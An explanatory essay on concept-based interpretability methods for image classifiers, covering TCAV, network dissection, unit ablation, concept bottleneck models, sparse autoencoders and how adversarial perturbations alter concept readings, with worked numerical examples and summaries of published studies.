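Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The researcher defines a concept by supplying example pictures, so it doesn't have to be one of the network's labels. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, the researcher would:

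1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear separator, which is a flat boundary with the striped pictures on one side and the random ones on the other.
4. Take the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the concept vector v, scaled to length 1.
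5. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along v.

The result of the last step is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the list of activations for picture x, h turns activations into the zebra score, and ∇h is the gradient of that score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is above zero.

Suppose the layer has only two units. The striped pictures have average activations of (4, 5), the random pictures have averages of (1, 1), and both groups are spread evenly around their averages. The best boundary is then at right angles to the line between the two averages, so v points along (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling. For one zebra photograph, the zebra score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the second. This gives

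S = 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

A step of 0.1 along the vector raises the zebra score by about 0.08. If the sensitivity S is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

The TCAV score doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept that raises the class score only slightly, but does so for every picture, gets a TCAV score of 1. In the last layer before the class scores, h is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every picture and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

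Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and reject the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this check removed a spurious result that dots mattered for recognising zebras.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. The word matched the object more often for some networks than for others. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without words to estimate how much it relied on the object. All four relied mainly on the object for cabs, but some relied more on the word for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. The researchers also showed 50 people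 saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network. People identified the more important cue from these maps only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How basketballs can give a vector for "orange"

A concept vector represents whatever separates the two sets of pictures, which may not be the concept the researcher intended. In an example from Freiesleben, basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, so the vector for "basketball" may actually represent "orange".

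For example, suppose one unit responds to the colour orange and another to the black seams of a ball. If basketball pictures average (5, 1) and random pictures average (1, 0), the vector points along (4, 1), or (0.97, 0.24) after scaling, so it represents almost entirely colour. A TCAV test might then indicate that a classifier uses basketballs to recognise pumpkins, because both are orange.

Choosing better counterexamples solves the problem in this case. If we compare the basketballs with oranges and pumpkins, which average (5, 0), the vector becomes (0, 1) and no longer includes colour. Kim and colleagues offer a version of TCAV that compares related concepts in this way, such as stripes with dots and meshes. But researchers can only correct for confusions they have thought of. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came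 first, perhaps because the vector had partly captured suits and ties.

The method also can't search for features that people have no concept of, because someone has to supply examples. A high score for stripes therefore doesn't rule out that the classifier also relies on faint patterns.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which the network stores it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, start from a simple model of the activations:

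a = α · s + β · d

Here α is the amount of the concept in the picture, s is the direction that stores it, and β · d is unrelated variation. To read α from the activations, we need a direction w with w · d = 0, which removes the unrelated variation, and w · s = 1.

Suppose s is (1, 0) and d is (1, 1). Then w is (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the unrelated variation. Now take a class score that depends only on the second unit. Adding more of the concept changes only the first unit, so the concept has no effect on the score. But moving along w also lowers the second unit. A TCAV test that used w would give S = −0.71 and wrongly report that the concept counts against the class. (In the zebra example, the two directions coincided because the activations were evenly spread.)

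Coactivation therefore concerns w and functional role concerns s. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the two directions together. Their method recovered the true pairs in artificial data, and in real networks its directions often matched labelled concepts better than those from standard methods. They also used it to correct a model's faulty behaviour, but only in a toy setting.

### Matching single units to words

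Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, start with the network's units and look for a concept that fits each one. They used a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to them. For each unit, the program highlights the 0.5% of locations where the unit is most active across the whole collection. It then compares the highlights with the labelled areas:

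overlap = (area in both) / (area in either)

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04.

Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low, but its meaning depends on how common the concept is. If the labelled area also covers 0.5% of the collection, an overlap of 0.04 means that less than 8% of the highlighted area falls on the concept. If the concept is "sky" and covers 5% of the collection, the overlap can't exceed 0.1, even if every highlight falls on sky. An overlap of 0.04 then means that about 42% of the highlighted area is sky, compared with 5% for random highlights. So the threshold is well above chance but can still allow a poor match.

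Freiesleben's other figures don't depend on the threshold alone. The best examples in the paper reach an overlap of only about 0.3. In the most readable network, a ResNet, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane".

Bau and colleagues asked people whether the automatic labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only the units that people could interpret, which were 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer.

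They also mixed the units of one layer by a random rotation. The rotated layer carries the same information, and a network could use it to classify pictures equally well, but it contained 80% fewer distinct detectors. Some concepts therefore line up with single units. Concept vectors don't need this alignment, because they can point in any direction.

### What happens when the units are removed

Overlap tests only coactivation. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tested functional role by switching off one unit at a time. In an AlexNet trained to recognise places, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50%.

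Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. He puts the typical loss of accuracy for a class at about 8%, and expects that removing all 37 airplane units would hardly affect the recognition of airplanes. However, when Zhou and colleagues removed the ten most important units for a class together, its accuracy fell by more than 40% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. A small loss from removing one unit may mean that other units do the same job.

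In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues found an even larger effect in a VGG-16 network trained on 365 types of scene. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of ski resorts. The top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
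|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result extended beyond ski resorts. When the researchers removed the top 20 units for each class in turn, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the ranking can't have been fitted to chance features of the test pictures.

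I think this answers much of Freiesleben's objection that the units have little effect. But it doesn't fully meet his criterion, because the researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, not by the concept they matched. A stricter test would remove every snow unit and check whether the network then treats ski slopes like similar scenes without snow. If it called them bedrooms instead, the units would affect the prediction without playing the role of snow.

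The 2020 experiments also show that a unit can be a useful detector even when its overlap with a concept is low. One unit had an overlap of only 0.09 with airplanes, and the network had never received a label for "airplane". Yet a simple cut-off on this unit's activity separated ImageNet's airplanes from its other objects with 85.6% accuracy, counting both groups equally.

### Counterfactuals without pictures

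Concept vectors also make it possible to search for a counterfactual among concepts instead of pixels. In Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, the search starts from a picture that the model has mislabelled, and the target class is the correct one. The method adds or subtracts concept vectors in the network's second-to-last layer until the label changes. It looks for the weights w that minimise

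L(y, t(a + Σ wᵢcᵢ)) + 0.1 · Σ|wᵢ| + 0.01 · ‖w‖

Here a is the picture's activations, cᵢ is the vector for concept i, t is the rest of the network, and L is the loss for the correct class y. The other two terms favour explanations that use few concepts. The program also can't add a concept that is already present, remove one that is absent, or add more of a concept than the training pictures contained.

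To test the method, the researchers trained 20 animal classifiers with planted shortcuts. In one, every training picture of a dog contained snow. They took pictures of dogs without snow that this classifier mislabelled, and checked whether the method ranked snow among its top three concepts out of more than 150. Averaged over the 20 classifiers, the method found the planted shortcut 95% of the time, compared with 4% on the same task for a control classifier without the shortcut. The difference shows that the answer came from the classifier's training and not just from the test pictures.

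A simpler version that tried one concept at a time reached 91%, so most of the success came from the concept vectors rather than the combined search. The method depends on its list of concepts, and when the planted concept was missing from the list, it returned related ones. It also has the basketball problem, since adding "snow" may partly mean adding white.

Unlike the methods that edit concepts in photographs, this method never produces a picture. An image generator therefore can't draw a convincing feature that the classifier ignores, but nobody can inspect the result either. Limiting each concept separately doesn't guarantee that any real photograph would produce the combined activations. Abid and colleagues had doctors check some medical explanations and left user studies to future work.

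### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the network. One part predicts named concepts from the picture, and another predicts the label from those concepts alone. For example, a model that grades arthritis in a knee X-ray might first predict "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space". A doctor who sees no bone spurs can correct that prediction, and the model recalculates the grade.

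Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a part to the bottleneck model that produces a second list of concepts for any requested class. In their example, an X-ray shows a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and the model reports grade 2. The counterfactual for grade 1 removes the narrow joint space and keeps the bone spurs. On bird pictures, the model assigned the requested class to 99.0% of its counterfactuals. For four existing search methods applied to a standard bottleneck model, the figure was between 66.2% and 95.2%.

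Learning to produce counterfactuals also changed the model. On artificial pictures where colour was strongly correlated with the class, changing the colour concept had an average effect of 0.17 on a standard model's predictions, about the same as changing the shape. The effect of colour on the new model's predictions was 0.02. Dominici and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to change as few concepts as possible, which favours the decisive ones. This is a useful way to train a classifier, but the counterfactuals describe the new model, not one a developer may already be using.

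These counterfactuals have an advantage over altered photographs because the label depends on the listed concepts, but they don't show whether the model detected "bone spurs" from the bone spurs themselves.

### What else a named concept can carry

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information about the label that the concept's name doesn't express. Suppose a model gives "curved beak" a score of 0.81 for one species and 0.84 for another. A reader would take both scores as "yes", but the part of the model that predicts the label can use the difference to tell the species apart. Rounding the scores to yes or no may not prevent this, because eight yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 256 species, and a typical bird model produces over a hundred such answers.

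*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined the standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and one annotator per photograph noted features such as wing colour. Most researchers replace these notes with a single list of 112 concepts for each species, decided by majority vote. A bird sitting in long grass is then labelled with its species' leg colour even if its legs are hidden.

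The annotators' labels and the species lists agree on only about 82% of picture and concept pairs. A model that matched the annotators' labels exactly would therefore score about 82% against the species lists. To score much higher, a model has to use the species to infer features that aren't visible in the picture. In the extreme case, it could identify the species first and get every concept right from that species' list. It would then be inferring the concepts from the species, the reverse of how it is supposed to work.

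To estimate how much the concepts alone can explain, the researchers trained classifiers on the annotators' notes without any pictures. The best identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas popular bottleneck models have reported accuracies above 70%. A model that relied only on the concepts might score above 37.5%, because the notes contain errors and a yes-or-no answer loses detail that a picture provides, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

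Additional information in the concept scores can be detected with a probe, a new classifier trained to predict the species from the frozen scores alone. With an ordinary ResNet-50 that sees the whole picture, the probe reached 72%. When each score could depend only on a small patch of the picture, it reached 43%, close to what the annotators' notes support. Most of the additional information must therefore have come from outside the patch, such as from other parts of the bird or the background. In a popular variant called a concept embedding model, the prediction also used internal numbers that the concept scores didn't capture.

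Restricting the model to patches didn't guarantee that it used the right one. With species-level labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the head. The researchers also covered the relevant body part, and the concept embedding model's scores barely changed. Such a score can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail the coactivation test, because it depends on the species instead of the visible part.

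This also undermines users' corrections. If the label predictor has learned to treat "curved beak" as a sign of a certain species, a user who corrects the "curved beak" score after looking at the beak also gives the predictor false evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test such corrections directly. They accept an earlier argument that leakage can be harmless, or even necessary, when the list of concepts is too short to determine the label.

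### Features that nobody named in advance

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without a list. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite activations a as a sum of directions:

a ≈ b + Σ zₖ · dₖ

Here b is a constant, and there are usually many more directions dₖ than units. Each direction is called a feature. Training encourages most of the amounts zₖ to be zero. Researchers hope that features are easier to interpret than units, which often respond to several unrelated things, but this training doesn't require features to match human concepts.

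*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features from CLIP and DINOv2, two general-purpose image networks, with human concept labels. For each concept, a program looked for a small group of features that were active on the pictures people had labeled with it. Longer lists of features produce more matches by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder.

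They then made pairs of artificial pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a solid or a striped belly. When the belly changes from solid to striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. This removes much of the ambiguity in the basketball example, because a feature that tracks something else should not respond to the change. Of the measures they compared, only their two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Longer lists of features matched the annotations better but could respond less reliably to the changed attribute. A good match on ordinary photographs can therefore be misleading, as it was for the bird concepts.

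*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether someone who has seen the pictures that activate a feature most strongly can predict where else it will be active. Most of the testing used a language model, which read captions of picture patches along with the feature's activity on them, proposed a concept, and then predicted the activity on new patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Over 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The most common measures of autoencoder quality didn't correlate strongly with this score.

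In a small survey, 16 people did the same task for two features. Most recognised "branches" and "water", but their predictions correlated with the features' real activity at only 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. People can evidently name a feature sensibly and still predict its behaviour only moderately well. On the 14 pictures that allowed a comparison, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Low scores may also be partly due to the captions, which lose visual detail.

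Looking at where a feature is active can also be misleading. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced which image patches activate a feature in a version of CLIP. These often differed from the patches where the feature was active, because the network mixes information from the whole picture. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" described it better. Inserting the patches identified as causes into pictures restored the feature's activity more effectively than inserting the most active patches.

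All three studies test what activates a feature. None of these tests changes a feature and then checks the label, so they don't show whether or how the feature affects the label. The older unit-removal experiments provide more direct evidence on that question.

### Why readable concepts don't prevent label flips

A concept reading is also calculated from pixels, so a faint pattern can change it. Bau and colleagues showed this in 2020 by altering a photograph of a ski resort to make a classifier label it "bedroom". The altered picture looked the same to people, but the network's units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while its units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places without those objects. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those most important to the original and target classes.

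This is evidence that a label can flip because the network misreads the objects in a picture, as in the earlier example of the panda's eye patches, and not only because it prioritizes the wrong features. It also shows that the name "bed unit" is only partly right, because the unit responds both to beds in ordinary photographs and to certain faint patterns that no person would call a bed.

A label can also flip while the concept reading stays the same. In the two-unit zebra example, the stripe vector was (0.6, 0.8) and the zebra score had a gradient of (2, −0.5). The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the stripe vector, so moving along it doesn't change the reading for stripes at all. But it changes the zebra score at a rate of

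2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9

This is more than twice the rate along the stripe vector. A classifier can therefore have a perfect TCAV score for stripes and still be easier to flip by changing something else.

Kim and colleagues found a difference of this general kind in a small experiment. They altered random noise and photographs of other things until a network labelled them "zebra". The TCAV scores for these pictures had a different distribution from those for pictures of real zebras. They suggest that unusual scores could warn of an attack, but caution that this may not be enough to defend against one. An attacker who knew about the check could try to imitate the normal scores too.

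When altering an image flips its label, a researcher can compare the concept readings before and after the change. If the reading for stripes drops sharply while people still see stripes, the network has failed to detect them. If the reading stays high but the label changes, other cues have outweighed the stripes.
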